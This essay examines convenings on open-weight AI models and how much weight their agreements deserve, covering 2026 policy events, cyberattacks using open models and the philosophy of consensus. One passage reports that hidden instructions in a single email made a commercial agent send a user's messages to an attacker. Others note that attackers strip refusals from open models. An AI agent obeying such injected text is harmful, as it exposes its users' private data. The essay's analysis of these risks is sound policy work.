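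By late 2026, people disagreed about whether the camps were converging. The July 2026 letter supporting open weights and Dario Amodei's reply both opposed a ban, which is consistent with convergence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies behind the letter also acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks". Many companies now mix open and closed releases. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer some open-weight models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, whose open Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, introduced its latest flagship without publishing the weights.

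But the hostility has returned. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* described a "schism in the AI sector", with executives from Anthropic and OpenAI expressing scepticism about open-weight models. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* complains that leaders of closed laboratories criticise their open competitors as inherently risky. OpenAI isn't clearly on either side, since it also signed the July letter and published gpt-oss.

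The participants were therefore right that most people hold views between the two extremes, though the argument has not stayed calm, if they expected it to. American policy has also moved away from the case-by-case approach they recommended. In the summer of 2026 the White House told developers that it would exempt open models from its voluntary tests, and in November the Republican chairs of two House committees urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. Both measures treat models by category, regardless of what each model can do. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* is closer to what the participants recommended. It proposes antitrust relief in exchange for scheduled open releases, but only of models that pass an independent evaluation of their risks.

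### Precautionary friction

The participants recommended "precautionary friction" for the riskier models. This means slowing a release while people learn more about the model, through methods such as staged release and structured access. A developer might let selected security researchers use the model first, then open it to paying customers, and consider publishing the weights only if the initial risk assessment still looked sound.

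Friction suits both camps because it slows a release without forbidding it. People who fear a model get time and evidence, and people who want the weights can still expect to get them. But the paper does not specify how long the friction should last, what evidence should end it, or whether a developer might have to keep the weights private permanently. All eighteen participants could have agreed that the invented company Tarn should delay its flaw-finding model, and still disagreed about whether to publish it six months later.

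The paper also gives two descriptions of the models that need friction. One covers models whose abilities pose risks that could outpace the available safeguards and benefits. The other covers "frontier" models, many of which should face some friction before developers publish the weights. A model can meet one description and not the other. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by several months, so it was arguably not at the frontier, but it could still build working attacks on Firefox. A rule that covered only frontier models would miss it. A new model that was the best at translation might be at the frontier without adding any serious danger.

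Several Chinese developers have since taken steps of this kind. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Eleven days would give software companies time to fix a few urgent flaws, but would not give slow-moving customers time to install the fixes.

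Moonshot relied mainly on a different precaution, removing hacking-related material from the training data and later training exercises while keeping general programming skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores. If they are correct, the model kept about nine-tenths of the measured ability. Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

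These companies probably weren't following the Bellagio paper. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, which gave Chinese developers a reason to be careful. Still, their conduct shows that a company can take precautions and publish weights. The Bellagio participants also wanted a wider choice of precautions, such as safeguards that are costly to remove, switches in chips that could disable a model, and models that stop working in certain situations. They also recommend stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks, and practice exercises for emergencies.

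### Openness and the release of weights

The participants held that openness involves more than publishing a model's weights, though supporters of open models often equate the two. They gave two examples. A developer might publish a model's weights under a permissive licence, but document it poorly and train it on little text outside English. A non-profit organisation with transparent management might keep its model's weights private, but give people in poor countries free access and plenty of help. The non-profit's model could do more for those people than the open-weight one. The participants therefore asked developers to state what they want openness to achieve and to show how publishing the weights would help.

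The view that openness is a spectrum still holds. Later work from the Columbia Convening supports it, and Columbia IGP calls for more precise terms than "open" and "closed". But a spectrum is more useful for describing benefits than for controlling misuse. Documentation, for example, doesn't help a developer recall a dangerous model, and a skilled attacker can use a model even if it is poorly documented.

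The participants treated the publication of weights as special because it gives people a broad, permanent ability to use and alter a model. They added that, in practice, a closed model can lose much of its safety advantage if the company lets customers modify it freely and does not watch for misuse, and that an open model does little to widen access if it is too expensive to run.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that published weights can increase both benefits and harms. The paper adds that they do so "not always symmetrically", but doesn't estimate which increase is larger. The July letter's signatories and Amodei later disagreed about that, so both could have accepted the paper's claim without changing their minds.

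### The missing baseline

The participants asked developers to compare a release's marginal risks with its marginal benefits. This goes further than the six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues, which estimates only the risks. The participants also wanted developers to look at the whole environment, including other models, other technologies and the people who use them. They suggested the information in search engines as one possible baseline but left the choice to further research.

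Moonshot's release shows why the choice matters, since the company could use the same measurements to describe it as harmless, safer or more dangerous. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, K3.1 Pro adds no danger as long as some other model is better at hacking. Compared with the version Moonshot trained without precautions, it looks somewhat safer. But it outperformed Moonshot's previous model on the same test, so anyone who had been using that model gained a better tool.

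Most people in the dispute now accept the general principle that marginal risk is worth estimating. Without a baseline, however, nobody can use it to decide whether a developer may publish a particular model. Under the same point, the participants also call for more monitoring of more capable models after release, which the developer of an open model can hardly provide. Elsewhere they suggest that social media platforms and business customers could help, although they note that customers may not want to share how they use a model.

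### Has a major company published a model that it shouldn't have?

In the fifth point, the participants say they "lack compelling evidence" that any major AI company has released an open model which, in retrospect, it "clearly" should not have. This wording puts the burden of proof on critics of open release. Someone who favoured restriction might have preferred to write, just as accurately, that nobody had compelling evidence that the releases were safe. The participants partly balanced their wording by calling their judgement tentative and warning readers not to take it as proof that pre-release testing works.

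A critic could have challenged the fifth point even in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had already concluded that open image models made it considerably easier to create sexual pictures of people without their consent. The participants knew about this harm, and they described small models, some designed to cause harm, as a neglected problem. But people often make such models by fine-tuning a popular open one, so the original release contributed to the harm. A defender of the point would have to argue, though many victims would disagree, that the original models' many legitimate uses outweighed the damage to victims, or at least that the balance was unclear.

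Since then, researchers have reported many cyberattacks that involved open-weight models. State-linked hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, according to researchers in Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, one group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks that month, mainly with DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine of them.

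These attacks show that criminals and spies find such models useful. They don't yet show that DeepSeek was wrong to publish its weights:

- Attackers can use DeepSeek's models through a hosted service, so they may not have needed the weights.
- They might have managed the same attacks with a closed model. The group that targeted 200 organisations also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify, and its software could apparently connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
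- The models have also helped many honest users, and nobody has compared that benefit with the damage.

The fifth point therefore can't be judged with confidence. Nobody has produced a case that clearly refutes it, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2024, when there were few reports of real attacks to investigate. Researchers could learn more by tracking what attackers do after a closed developer bans them. If attackers continue at the same pace with a downloaded model, the published weights have made the ban ineffective, but if they slow down or give up, the closed model was giving them something the open one could not.

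### Explaining a release, and comparing models with software

Nobody can predict all the effects of a release, so the people deciding on it must judge how much risk is acceptable. The participants called this a value judgement and set minimum standards for it. Decision-makers should reason carefully, treat similar cases alike, consider society's interests as well as their own, and explain their decisions publicly. In 2024 a few companies were making most of these decisions, largely in private, based on commercial incentives and developing norms.

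Few people object to these standards, but companies have followed them unevenly. OpenAI published its reasons and test results when it released gpt-oss. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, although one of its policy directors had signed the Bellagio paper the year before. A deeper weakness is that the standards let a developer tolerate a great deal of risk if it explains this openly and consistently, even though hospitals and banks would bear much of that risk without having agreed to it.

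The seventh point, that open models differ from open-source software, weakens a common argument for openness. Open-source programs can become safer because anyone can read the code, work out exactly what it does and find mistakes. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't let anyone analyse the model's behaviour nearly as fully. The good security record of open-source software is therefore not strong evidence that open models will be safe. It is still some evidence, because outsiders can learn a lot by testing a model.

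The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI a few months after the paper. The distinction between open-source and open-weight models still holds, but many people ignore it. The Cato Institute's article, for example, uses "open-source" in its title but also discusses open-weight models. A law that used the term this loosely could exempt far more models than its drafters intended.

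### The seventeen open questions

Bateman and colleagues devote more than half of the paper to questions they could not answer. For many of these questions, they set out competing views instead of looking for wording that everyone could accept. Readers learn much more about the disagreement from those views than from the seven points.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | How much does publishing the weights matter? Do people need a common list of benefits and harms? How can researchers study gradual and indirect effects? How can rules keep up with rapid change in the industry? |
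| Better evidence | Which tests do people need, and why? What can better tests achieve? How well does monitoring after release work? What part should governments play in testing? |
| Limits on risk | Do companies' own risk thresholds work? Should a threshold be a number or a description? What other precautions are possible? |
| Decisions within a country | How should companies and governments share responsibility? Which existing rules need more work? How can both experts and the public take part? |
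| International affairs | Which rules should be international? How can governments overcome their rivalry? How should rich countries work with poorer ones? |

**How much does publishing the weights matter?** In theory, the developer of a closed model can catch people who misuse it. The participants questioned how often this happens, because companies' monitoring was immature, uneven and hard for outsiders to check. They also questioned the benefits of openness, for which they found mostly anecdotal evidence. They said each new release might matter less if open models kept becoming more numerous and capable, but called this only one scenario.

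There is now some evidence on each side. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and reported them. It could not have done this if they had been running a downloaded model. But when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards of leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead.

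Ordinary criminals are harder to assess. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026 and found that they used both closed and open-weight models, almost always older versions. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* explains that newer models can be expensive. A short delay before publishing a new model may therefore do little to stop such groups, because they would not have used it in its first months anyway. Later on, only a closed developer can retire its old versions.

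**Do people need a common list of harms?** Some people worry most about present harms, such as nonconsensual sexual images. Others worry about larger dangers that have not happened, such as humans losing control of AI. Even the word "catastrophic" is in dispute, since a present harm can be catastrophic for its victim. The participants thought a shared list could help people compare measurements and find common priorities. They suggested that preventing the abuse of women and children through AI-generated images might already be a common priority. By 2024, researchers had proposed several credible lists, but none had won broad agreement.

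The participants also considered that a common list might be unnecessary. Sunstein's work on incompletely theorized agreements supports this, because people can back the same measure for different reasons. Still, a list would have been useful in 2026. The July letter was about cyberattacks, while Amodei's reply was mostly about biology. A shared list, even one that didn't rank the two dangers, would have made it obvious that they addressed different questions.

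The participants agreed that current tests of AI models had serious faults. Researchers ran them differently, often could not repeat one another's results, and did not reproduce real conditions. More funding could solve some of these problems, for example by paying for more experts in subjects such as biology, and standard measures may develop as the field matures. But no test before release can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

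Participants disagreed about what would happen if the tests improved. Some hoped better tests would show how close a model is to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep arguing about where the danger zone begins, so decision-makers would have to fall back on a simpler rule. One such rule is the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible great harm before scientists have fully established its cause.

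A joint British and American test from July 2026 illustrates the disagreement. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test largely settled whether K3 could hack as well as its American rivals, but not whether a model that scores 32.2% is safe to publish, which depends on how much damage it could do and how much damage people will accept.

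The participants also warned that people with an interest in delay could exploit the limits of testing, as companies did in the disputes over tobacco and greenhouse gases. A developer could oppose every rule until a perfect test exists. An opponent of open release could likewise demand proof of safety that no test can supply. The participants concluded that governments need procedures that work with incomplete evidence.

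**Who should decide?** The participants wanted to combine the strengths of companies, which know the technology and can act quickly, with those of governments, which have a duty to the public. Competition can push companies into short-sighted decisions, while governments can be slow and special interests can capture them. They suggested that companies and civil society groups could set up independent foundations to write the standard for releasing a model. Governments could require developers to buy a large amount of insurance, so that insurers would charge careless companies more. Special funds could pay for lawsuits against people who break a model's licence, and better protection for whistleblowers could help employees report dangers.

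Open models would be difficult to insure. An insurer can ask a closed developer to fix a problem or shut down a service, but for an open model it would have to cover copies that stay in use for years. An independent foundation looks more practical, although it would need a way to enforce its standard on developers.

The participants also wanted ordinary people, who know how AI affects their own lives, to have a substantial role. They ruled out public votes on technical matters and public vetoes over private decisions, but they rejected consultations that change nothing. They did not describe a middle option.

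Governments have since given different answers. In the United States, developers still decide whether to publish a model, subject to state laws. The White House has strongly supported open weights and is considering only a disclosure rule for companies that use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. China's draft export rules could give the state much more control by restricting the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, companies such as Moonshot may no longer be able to decide for themselves whether to publish.

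## What did other convenings on open models produce?

Participants at Bellagio disagreed about whether developers should publish certain models. Most people at the other main meetings of 2023 and 2024 already supported openness, and they discussed how to make open models safer and more useful. Their lists of safeguards, surveys of tools and advice to governments are more practical than the Bellagio paper, but less useful for deciding which models to keep private.

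### Thirteen speakers at the Stanford-Princeton workshop

In September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2, research centres at Stanford and Princeton held a workshop on developing and using open models responsibly. It had a keynote speech and three panels, on principles, practices and policy. A summary by Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, records the thirteen speakers' separate positions rather than a joint statement.

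Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, argued that openness makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard because outsiders will examine their work. She said Meta starts every AI project intending to publish every part of it, although it sometimes decides not to. William Isaac of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that developers have less control over a model after a very open release, but others learn less from a very closed one. He added that releasing highly capable systems is "not costless".

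The strongest supporters of openness also disagreed with one another. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face considered openness a requirement of responsible development, because he saw no other way to give people meaningful transparency or a means of redress. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, thought it was enough for some developers to be radically transparent, so that researchers could answer important questions. Biderman's position leaves much more room than Jernite's for a company to keep a dangerous model private while researchers study other models.

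Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had studied attacks that get past models' safety filters, saw no guarantee that closed models are more secure than open ones. He called some weaknesses in both "unpatchable bugs". The developer of a closed model can still block an attacker it notices.

The policy panel anticipated several later laws. Peter Cihon of GitHub proposed that the European Union require every open developer to assess risks and provide technical documentation, with further duties only for models above a threshold. The final AI Act also has two tiers, but its lower tier is lighter than Cihon's because it exempts most open developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, recommended a way of reporting harmful events, and California now requires developers to report some incidents. He also asked whether open models add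 enough risk, compared with what would happen without them, to need any special rules. The following year, Kapoor, Bommasani and others published their six-step method for estimating that added risk.

In Klyman's account, no speaker argued for keeping the most capable models closed, although American legislators were then considering licences for developers. The audience could compare thirteen positions, but nobody had to work out whether, for instance, Jernite and Biderman could support the same rule.

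### What the first Columbia meeting told policymakers

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held their first convening on 29 February 2024. Alix Dunn, a professional facilitator, took part in the one-day event. Participants used a background paper and existing research to discuss which parts of an AI system a developer can open and what people gain or lose from opening each one.

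Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) describes a community with varied opinions. Some people favour staged release, while others want every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. Some value openness for its own sake, others because it helps competition or exposes violations of civil rights. But these views all concern how to pursue openness. The 44 people on the published list included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and about a quarter had a role at Mozilla or one of its offshoots.

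The hosts started from the view that some policymakers had blamed open access for safety risks without rigorous evidence, according to Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence*. They also criticised supporters of openness for praising it without explaining how to obtain its benefits.

The meeting produced two short memoranda as well as the framework for describing openness. The technical memorandum describes openness as a spectrum, as a score on several criteria, or as a threshold that a system either meets or fails, without choosing among these views. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* explains that the organisation prefers a threshold.

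The other memorandum gives advice to governments. Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, makes thirteen recommendations, in three groups:

- To encourage openness, governments should support standard definitions, reward developers for disclosing how they build their systems, update competition law, and help smaller organisations get computing power.
- To reduce risks, they should require assessments of certain AI applications before widespread deployment, and let a regulator review the results. They should also develop standards for independent audits, update privacy law, make clear who is liable for harm, and cooperate internationally.
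- To build up the industry, they should pay for open research and training, adapt copyright law to open licences, and involve the public.

Tiwari expects audits to begin as voluntary and eventually be required by law. This goes further than the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, which Mozilla also signed. Support for openness is therefore compatible with demanding safety rules. It is hard to know how many participants supported each recommendation, because Tiwari wrote the memorandum with three reviewers and the participants did not sign it.

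The advice is also hard to apply to the invented company Tarn and its flaw-finding model. The required assessments would cover "AI applications", such as a service that uses the model to check a hospital's software. Tarn plans to publish only a model, and Tiwari doesn't say whether it would need an assessment first. The memorandum lists two drawbacks of publishing weights, that people may alter them maliciously or exploit the model without authorisation. It omits the critics' main objection, that the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use.

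### Dividing the safeguards among four groups

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub on 11 April 2024. It afterwards published fifteen safeguards in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which assigns each one to people at different stages in the life of a model. A model provider trains and publishes the model, a model adapter fine-tunes it, a hosting service makes it available, and an application developer builds a product with it.

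For example, groups at each stage can act against sexual images made without the subject's consent. The model provider can screen the training data, and whoever adapts the model can add filters. A hosting service can remove models altered to produce such images, an application developer can let people report abuse, and social media companies can limit how far the images spread. If one group does nothing, the others can still prevent some of the harm.

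The table counts the safeguards for which each group has the main responsibility, alone or with others.

| Group | Safeguards out of 15 | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 12 | Filter the training data, test the model, release it in stages | They can't withdraw published weights or see how people use private copies |
| Model adapters | 1 | Add safety measures suited to the new use | Small developers may lack the money and staff |
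| Hosting services | 5 | Moderate the models they host, enforce their rules | Their rules affect people who upload models more than people who download them |
| Application developers | 6 | Filter content, monitor users | They can't predict every kind of misuse |

The approach spreads responsibility, but providers still have a leading part in twelve of the fifteen safeguards. Adapters lead on only one, even though their changes can weaken a model's protections. Partnership on AI expects that governments may need to pay closer attention to adapters as their part of the industry grows. Its list of workshop participants includes Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and the Allen Institute for AI. It does not include Meta, then one of the best-known publishers of open models, or Hugging Face, which hosts many of them. Both companies have important duties under the scheme but seem to have had no part in the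 workshop discussion.

Partnership on AI separates careless use from deliberate misuse, two dangers that people often discuss together. A careless user may follow good documentation or accept a filter, but someone who deliberately removes the safeguards will do neither. A criminal using Tarn's model, for example, would never become one of the responsible application developers in the table. Governments may therefore have to protect the public in other ways, such as security rules at biological laboratories.

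The document is also more cautious about release than its subject might suggest. It relays a suggestion that developers test open models to a higher standard than closed ones. It also repeats Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance that providers of frontier models should "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" if the models can learn by themselves in new ways or act directly in the world. Few models fit that description in 2023, but by 2026 GLM-5.3 probably did. Partnership on AI acknowledges, however, that nobody had yet defined the level of risk at which a developer should decide against open release.

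### A day in San Francisco

Mozilla and Columbia prepared more thoroughly for their second convening. A working group of twelve spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. More than 45 experts met in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The French government co-sponsored the event as part of its preparations for the February 2025 AI Action Summit, and its minister for AI gave the closing remarks, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*.

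The participants came from a wider range of organisations than in February. They included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, as well as a French official and an adviser to the American AI Safety Institute. David Krueger, the professor who doubts that existing tests can show a system to be safe, also attended. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic was listed, as in February.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, published the proceedings in June 2025. They had three main outputs: a research agenda, a survey of safety tools for people building products with open models, and a comparison of content filters. The agenda has five directions:

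- **Participation:** how communities can help shape the safety measures that affect them.
- **Content filters:** how to build filters that developers can adjust and that work on speech and video as well as text.
- **Safety tools:** which tools developers already have, and which are missing.
- **Agents:** how to make AI systems safe when they take actions, such as booking travel or changing software.
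- **Definitions of harm:** what governments and large companies leave out when they define safety.

The organisers chose these five directions before the meeting. *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024), published the day before, listed the same five subjects as the tracks for discussion. Participants could add detail and identify gaps.

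For agents, the gap concerns actions that are harmless one at a time. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can check a balance, save payment details and schedule transfers. A safeguard that checks each transfer separately might flag one of $30,000 but would let through three of $9,999 scheduled at three in the morning. François and colleagues therefore want tools that assess the whole sequence of an agent's actions. They also report that one commercial agent, Proxy, had no defence against hostile instructions hidden in the material it read. Kapoor, a co-author, had found that a single email could make it summarise a user's messages and send them to an attacker.

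The survey of tools covers five kinds of risk, from privacy breaches to attacks on a model's safeguards. For each, it lists tools for preparing data, tuning the model, filtering content, testing the system and monitoring it in use. Some of the worst gaps were in child safety. François and colleagues found no open test for it, and developers can't easily build one because the law restricts possession of the abuse material they would need. The existing filters mostly compared images with a database of known abuse material, so they could miss new images made by AI.

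Language was the clearest gap in the comparison of filters. Thirteen of the twenty filters in the table work only in English, so a developer in a non-English-speaking country may have to use a filter without knowing how well it works. Google's Perspective API blocked more content in German than in other languages. Only one of the twenty filters accepts images as well as text, though developers have since made some progress on images with tools such as Mistral's Shieldstral.

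The hosts also acted on some of the findings by launching ROOST, a project that builds open safety software, including tools to detect known images of child abuse and help moderators report them. Other developers can install this software, but it does little about the dangers of hacking or biological weapons. François and colleagues say their recommendations informed the Paris summit, but do not identify a decision that changed as a result.

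### Whose system is it?

François and colleagues base their approach on a claim also made in the first Columbia paper, that safety is a property of whole systems at least as much as of models. Their example is hospital transcription tools that invented medical treatments. The same mistake would matter much less in a program that writes stories. Nobody can judge how safe a model is without knowing where people will use it, what checks surround it and who will be harmed if it fails.

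The comparison with cars also shows that engineers have to decide whose safety counts, since a larger car may protect its passengers but put pedestrians in more danger. François and colleagues argue that AI companies focus too much on the people who use their products and too little on others the products affect, including people in wars and applicants for public benefits.

This is a strong argument for testing complete products, but it does not resolve the main safety objection to open weights, because a criminal who downloads a model such as Tarn's can control the whole system and leave out every filter on the Columbia list.

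The proceedings largely exclude this case. François and colleagues focused on unintended harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and set aside attacks by experienced adversaries. They acknowledge that this left out important risks, but explain that the debate over openness had concentrated on malicious people and neglected harm from ordinary mistakes and casual abuse. Their focus was reasonable for a one-day meeting of people who build products, but the results don't show that the excluded risks are small.

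They do offer one reply about attackers, quoting the American government's cybersecurity agency, which wrote that security specialists generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often obtain such tools anyway. This is indirect evidence about AI models. Two of the authors, Deborah Raji and Aviya Skowron, had also signed the Bellagio paper, which warns that open models differ from open-source software.

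The focus on product developers also meant that participants mostly left aside anything done before or during a model's main training, except removing child abuse material from image datasets. Filtering training data and building in removable modules both happen at that stage, and a hospital that buys a product can't do either one later.

A defender of the system view could count society's defences, such as screening DNA orders, as part of the system. Those defences take time to prepare, so the question of whether to delay a release arises again.

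### Meetings of supporters and meetings of opponents

The organisers' questions and guest lists explain much of the difference between the results.

| Meeting | Who came | What the organisers asked | What it produced | Views missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Princeton, September 2023 | Speakers from Meta, Google DeepMind, open-source groups, universities and the US government | How can people develop and use open models responsibly? | Recordings and a summary of each position | People who wanted to keep advanced models closed |
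| Columbia, February 2024 | Over 40 people from open-source companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society | What should "open" mean in AI? | Two memoranda and a framework | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Partnership on AI and GitHub, April 2024 | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Who should apply which safeguards to open models? | Fifteen safeguards, with the people responsible and the limits | Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic |
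| Bellagio, April 2024 | Experts from both sides, including staff of Meta and Anthropic | What do people with opposed views agree on? | Seven points of agreement and seventeen open questions | Chinese AI companies |
| Columbia, November 2024 | Over 45 people, including staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral | How can openness help make AI safer? | A research agenda, a survey of tools and a comparison of filters | OpenAI, Anthropic and biosecurity organisations |

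No Chinese AI companies took part in any of the five meetings. Many guests also attended more than one. Klyman, for example, attended both Columbia meetings and the Partnership on AI workshop, reviewed Tiwari's memorandum and wrote the summary of the Stanford-Princeton event. Skowron took part in both Columbia meetings and signed the Bellagio paper. Because of this overlap, when several of these documents support the same idea, such as measuring the risk a release adds to what people could do without it, the support comes from fewer independent groups than there are documents.

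People who already agree on a goal can use the day to work out details. The second Columbia group could compare twenty filters because nobody needed to argue first about whether open models should exist. But people who agree also give their starting assumption little scrutiny. None of the group's five tracks gave participants an obvious occasion to argue that some models should stay private, so inviting a wider range of people would not by itself have changed the question under discussion.

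At Bellagio, the organisers put the assumption itself up for discussion, and the effort went into finding wording that both sides could sign. The Columbia and Partnership on AI groups could put that effort into practical matters.

A group like the second Columbia convening would help Tarn by suggesting filters for hospitals that use the model, tests in several languages, and a way to report accidents. It would probably not discuss whether Tarn should publish next month. A group like the one at Bellagio would discuss that first, and might agree that Tarn should wait but not on how long.

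An organiser could combine the two designs by having opponents meet first to settle on a six-month delay, then having a more practical group decide which software makers get early access and what documentation they need. The reverse order would be riskier, because if supporters of openness published a detailed release plan before the critics had met, the critics might reasonably conclude that Tarn had already decided.

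## How much weight does an agreement reached at a convening deserve?

An agreement can matter because it is evidence that the participants are right, or because it changes what developers and governments do. It may do only one of these, as when everyone ignores a correct conclusion or companies keep a promise that turns out to be useless. Philosophers of science have mostly studied agreement as evidence, using examples from medicine and climate research, and their tests also work for meetings on open models.

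### When agreement is evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that someone who can't check a claim may rely on experts' agreement about it only if the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for that agreement. The experts may instead be right by luck, like someone who happens to look at a stopped watch at the correct time. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they may have reasons to agree in public that are unrelated to whether the claim is true.

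Miller proposes three conditions that together make those explanations unlikely. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Social calibration:** the experts use the same terms, basic assumptions and standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience:** different lines of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

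Miller uses a hypothetical example to show why diversity matters even when the evidence looks good. In it, several kinds of study support a consensus that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. Then an outsider learns that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies. The findings are the same, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

Different interests can also push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from antacids that patients had to keep taking. Similar caution applies to the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, because many companies had commercial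 reasons to sign it. Its more than 250 signatures show that open weights have wide support, but they add little evidence that openness favours defenders.

This complicates the case for incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Such an agreement can be very useful politically, but it is good evidence for the measure only if those reasons draw on different evidence rather than different interests.

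Miller discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's principle that another person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an outsider sees a 50% chance that a six-month delay would prevent most attacks with the invented company Tarn's flaw-finding model. A security researcher has a 90% chance of endorsing this claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so her endorsement triples the odds that it is true. Endorsements from three such researchers with independent evidence would raise the outsider's confidence to about 96%, but only to 75% if all three relied on the same study. An endorsement from someone whose employer wants the delay, and who has a 90% chance of signing whether or not the claim is true, would not change the outsider's confidence.

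Miller thinks Goldman's principle is too strict as a test of whole groups, because people who discuss a question and divide up the work can reach better conclusions than people working alone. But the principle is a good reason not to count documents from meetings with overlapping guest lists as fully independent.

Outsiders also can't infer from the Bellagio paper that each of its eighteen signatories privately accepted every point. On the account Miller adopts from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group holds a view when its members have agreed to let it stand as the group's position, which a member can do without believing it.

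### What medical consensus conferences achieved

Health agencies have held many meetings to settle disputed scientific questions. Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, proposes judging them by whether they consider all the available evidence, assess its quality in several ways, and narrow the disagreement. He argues that conferences tend to do well on the evidence but have trouble narrowing the disagreement.

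In 2006, for example, Canada's public health agency invited virologists, infectious-disease doctors, epidemiologists and occupational-health experts to discuss how influenza spreads. Some thought people mainly caught it by touch, and others thought fine droplets could carry it a long way through the air. Over two days they examined animal experiments, mathematical models and anecdotes about outbreaks on aeroplanes, and criticised one another's evidence. They didn't settle the question, and neither did similar meetings in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization.

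An American panel in the 1950s handled its disagreement much worse. The National Academy of Sciences asked a group of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. Their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, yet the published report claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". According to the historian John Beatty, whom both Miller and Stegenga cite, the geneticists feared that if they looked divided, physicists would take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

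By this standard, the Bellagio paper is more trustworthy than a more united document might have been, because readers can see from its long list of open questions that the signatories narrowed the disagreement very little.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, doubts that such conferences contribute much to science. She studied a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), now closed, in which a panel without a stake in the question heard the evidence and wrote a statement. According to Miller's summary in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, she argues that a conference is premature if the evidence can't yet support a conclusion and redundant if the evidence is already clear. It is useful only in the short period when there is enough evidence but researchers haven't yet seen what it shows, and the NIH usually missed that period. For instance, its 1994 conference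 on the bacteria that cause ulcers took place after researchers had already agreed. Solomon suggested that statistically combining the results of existing studies would be quicker and at least as good. Stegenga replies that such analyses can also contradict one another.

Both halves of Solomon's argument apply to open models. When the Bellagio group met in April 2024, nobody had good measurements of how many additional attacks published models had led to, so any agreement about that would have been premature. Researchers had already shown repeatedly that users can remove an open model's refusals, so they didn't need a convening to settle that question.

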